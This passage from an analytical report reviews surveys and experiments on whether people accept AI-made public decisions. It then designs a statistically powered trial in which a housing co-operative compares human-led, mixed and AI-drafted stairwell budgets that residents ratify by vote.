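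| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026, 69 countries | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026, 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 49.7% an AI that helps them understand while they decide |

The surveys covered different countries, so wording can't explain every difference between them. But the last two answers come from the same round, and the share favouring AI falls from 36.6% to 3.7%. These answers are compatible because the first question compares AI with politicians, while the second also lets people choose to decide for themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them.

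The 51% figure calls for more caution because the question combined two proposals, so somebody who only wanted a smaller parliament might have said yes. The wording also included a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests. Respondents had no "don't know" option, which 41% of Europeans chose in the same survey when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China. Support ranged from 66% in Spain to 31% in the United Kingdom, and was 40% in the United States and 75% in China. IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, went further than the question, which was about giving an algorithm some of the seats.

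Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of participants in a Global Dialogue trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots *more* than elected representatives. Someone who trusts both equally would count towards the first figure but not the second. The same organisation's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. But the organisation's own index puts agreement with a very similar statement at 37%, and Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38% for a round with 1,052 participants.

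People's views also depend on the kind of decision. In the 2026 round, 47.8% wanted help from AI with decisions about spending local taxes or resources, and 28.0% wanted it from humans. But 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately. The participants were mostly urban and used to digital technology, and 67% were under 35. In the 2021 European survey, over 60% of people aged 25 to 34 liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament, but most people over 55 opposed it. The co-operative therefore can't rely on Global Dialogues to predict what its 160 older households will think.

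### Experiments with human, AI and mixed decisions

Experiments can separate the effect of the decision-maker from the effect of the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, includes an early one by Starke and Lünich (2020). In April 2019, they randomly assigned 572 members of a German online panel to read about one of three ways to set the European Union's yearly budget. Politicians decided, an algorithm decided, or an algorithm made suggestions that politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same budget. They then rated the process on five-point scales, with these results compared with politicians deciding alone:

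| What participants rated | Algorithm alone | Algorithm suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people like them could take part and have influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput: the process was fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No reliable difference |
| Output: the decision would achieve its goals | 0.22 lower | No reliable difference |
| Output: they accepted and agreed with the decision | 0.35 lower | No reliable difference |

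The algorithm alone scored lower than politicians alone on every measure, although its description said it would use all the available data to get the best result. When politicians kept the final decision, only the input score fell. Politicians alone had scored 1.9 out of 5 for input, so participants already felt they had little say and thought an algorithm would give them even less. The co-operative's members would ratify the budget themselves, which might avoid this loss, but the experiment didn't test a vote by citizens. Its participants were also unpaid volunteers who had never used such a system, and 59% of them had been through higher education.

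Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when people learn more about the risks. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and listed the advantages, and some of these added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government could no longer manage without AI, that nobody could see how the AI decided, or that people couldn't properly challenge its decisions.

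Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised their sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When people also read about any of the three risks, their trust fell below its level for human officials, and their sense of losing control reached about 5.4, compared with 4.14 for officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of them wanted the state to use less AI.

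The co-operative's charter addresses all three risks through its month of manual work, its public explanations and its appeals. Wuttke and colleagues did not test a description with such safeguards, so their results don't show how much trust the safeguards would restore. A 2023 experiment in Belgium, also covered in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, suggested that more human involvement and a way to appeal could improve people's views. A paragraph or two was enough to change what people said about their national government, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would feel after a year with a real system.

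Anthis and colleagues had 746 people in the United States each try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety, in random order. In one, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI delegate interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with a delegate and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated the delegate process about as fair as speaking for themselves.

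The size of these differences depended on how the researchers measured them. The delegates' lead over the single AI was 0.33 standard deviations when participants compared the processes at the end, but only 0.08 when they rated each one during the process. An AI system wrote the budget in all three processes, so the experiment compares ways of taking part and can't show whether people would prefer a human committee.

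### Losing, and acting on what one says

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The Germans read about a budget that most of them would hardly notice, the British read about hypothetical cases, and the Americans divided money that didn't exist. Fulay gave every participant an unwelcome result, but varied how it was presented rather than who had decided it. None of these experiments shows whether an older resident who lost the vote on the lift would accept the decision more readily from her neighbours or from a machine. She might prefer a machine because it bears no grudges, or her neighbours because she can argue with them and vote against them next year.

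Evidence that stated trust predicts behaviour is also thin. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. But early attempts to put AI representatives on the ballot, in countries from New Zealand to Denmark, attracted media attention but few votes. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support in later elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. Votes also depend on the candidate and the campaign, so these results don't prove that the survey answers were insincere.

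Some stated intentions are easier to check. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 round, 77.2% of people said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what the decision would mean for their household. The co-operative could send such reports to 200 randomly chosen households before an ordinary vote and compare their turnout with that of the other 200.

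### A trial on the stairs

The co-operative could find out more by having members live with real decisions made in different ways. It can't give the same lift to half of the households under one system and to the other half under another, but it can divide up smaller decisions. Suppose its buildings have 20 stairwells, each shared by 12 families and 8 older households. In each round of the trial, every stairwell gets €200 for an improvement such as a bench, a pram rack or better lighting. The stairwell uses one of three arrangements:

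1. **Human-led.** Two residents drawn by lot ask their neighbours what they want and write a proposal without using AI.
2. **Mixed.** The AI system summarises the neighbours' requests and estimates costs, and the two residents write the proposal.
3. **AI-led with ratification.** The system collects the requests and writes the proposal, which nobody edits.

The 20 households then vote on the proposal, and no money is spent unless a majority of those voting agree. All three arrangements must end with the same kind of vote, because if members voted only on the AI's proposals, a good result might come from the vote and not from the AI. Each stairwell tries all three arrangements over three rounds, in an order drawn by lot. The charter lets the system draft only the yearly budget, so the members' meeting would have to authorise the trial.

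Turnout is the most useful measure because it records what all 400 households do, including those that never answer surveys. Appeals are harder to interpret, because a low number might mean that people are content or that they have given up. The co-operative should therefore count how many appeals succeed and ask some households that didn't appeal whether they considered appealing. After each round, it could also use a short anonymous questionnaire to ask households whether the decision was fair and whether they would accept the same arrangement again. The questions about the system and its supplier should be separate, since 55% of people in the 2025 index trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. A person should run the questionnaire, because an AI interviewer can influence people's answers.

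Each household should name its first choice before anyone writes a proposal, and it counts as having lost if the stairwell funds something else. The co-operative should report how many households lost as well as how they felt, because human-led and AI proposals may produce different losers. If the human-led proposals disappoint ten households in a stairwell and the AI's disappoint only six, those six may be the hardest to please, and their answers could make the AI look worse even though it satisfied more households. Comparing what losing households say with whether they vote in the next round would test whether stated acceptance predicts behaviour.

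Members might dislike a proposal just because an AI wrote it. To test this before the trial, the co-operative could show 40 members a few old proposals without saying who wrote them, ask for ratings, then reveal the authors and ask for ratings again. During the trial, members should know who wrote each proposal they vote on.

### What 400 households can show

Wuttke and colleagues recruited about 1,200 people to have a better than 90% chance of detecting the effects they expected. The co-operative has a third as many households, and some won't reply. Suppose about 60% of households find a decision fair, and each household tries only one arrangement. That gives about 133 households per arrangement, and if 60% of them reply, 80 answers. The smallest difference between two arrangements that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

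2.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 80) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. If 65% found human-led decisions fair and 50% found the AI's fair, the trial would probably miss it.

If each household tries all three arrangements, every household that replies contributes to every comparison, so each arrangement gets 240 replies instead of 80. Comparing answers from the same household also largely cancels out some households' habit of approving or disapproving of everything. If a household's answers about two arrangements have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be with the same number of replies from separate households.

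| What the co-operative compares | Replies | Smallest difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One arrangement per household, everyone | 80 per arrangement | 22 points |
| One arrangement per household, older residents only | 32 per arrangement | 34 points |
| All three arrangements, everyone | 240 | 9 points |
| All three arrangements, older residents only | 96 | 14 points |
| All three arrangements, how differently families and older residents react | 144 and 96 | 18 points |

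The last row matters most to this co-operative. If switching to the AI lowered approval by 2 points among families and 14 points among older residents, the trial would probably not detect the difference between the two groups.

These figures are a little optimistic, because neighbours who vote on the same proposal tend to react alike. With 12 replies per stairwell and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours, the 9 points become about 11. The co-operative could therefore find "no significant difference" despite a real fall of 8 points, or 32 households. Turnout is somewhat easier to compare because the co-operative can count everybody. If about half the households vote, it could detect a difference of around 7 points.

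### Novelty and volunteers

People may vote on the AI's first proposal out of curiosity. Drawing the order of the rounds by lot prevents the excitement of a first round from favouring one arrangement, but the AI itself will still be new to members. The co-operative should therefore repeat all three rounds about six months later, bringing the cost of the improvements to €24,000. Suppose turnout for the AI's proposals is 60% the first time and 45% the second, while turnout for human-led proposals stays at 50%. The first three rounds alone would show a ten-point advantage for the AI and miss the later drop in members' interest.

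Volunteers would be easier to recruit but could be even more misleading. If 100 households signed up and 80 approved of the system, the trial would show 80% approval. If only 120 of the other 300 households would have approved, the true figure is 50%. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who already used AI or felt positive about it were more satisfied with every process. This was also a weakness of the Agent Village trial, whose participants were unusually keen on technology. The co-operative should include every stairwell and let people vote and answer on paper. A household that doesn't want the system to process its comments should still be able to vote.

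### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

After the trial, supporters of the system could point to whichever measure went well. Wuttke and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues both registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the co-operative can do something similar by publishing its conditions for failure before the first round. The AI-led arrangement might fail if any of the following happens in the second set of rounds:

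- Turnout is at least 10 points lower than for human-led decisions.
- Among the families who lost, or among the older residents who lost, fewer than half would accept the arrangement again.
- The gap in approval between families and older residents is at least 10 points wider than under human-led decisions.
- Members win appeals against more than 3 of the 20 AI-led decisions.
- The system spends any money before the vote.

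Small numbers make some of these conditions unreliable. If we ignore the resemblance between neighbours, a system that didn't widen the gap between the two groups would still fail the third condition about one time in sixteen, and one that widened it by 15 points would pass about one time in five. A stricter limit would catch more bad systems but also reject more harmless ones, so members should weigh both risks when choosing it.

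If the AI-led arrangement fails but the mixed one does well, the co-operative can keep the system as an adviser. If the results are unclear, it should leave the proposals to people for now, since a delay does little harm and members can run another trial. A pass would also show only that members accept the kinds of decision the trial tested. Members who accept a bench they didn't want, at €10 per household, have not shown that they would accept losing a €30,000 lift.
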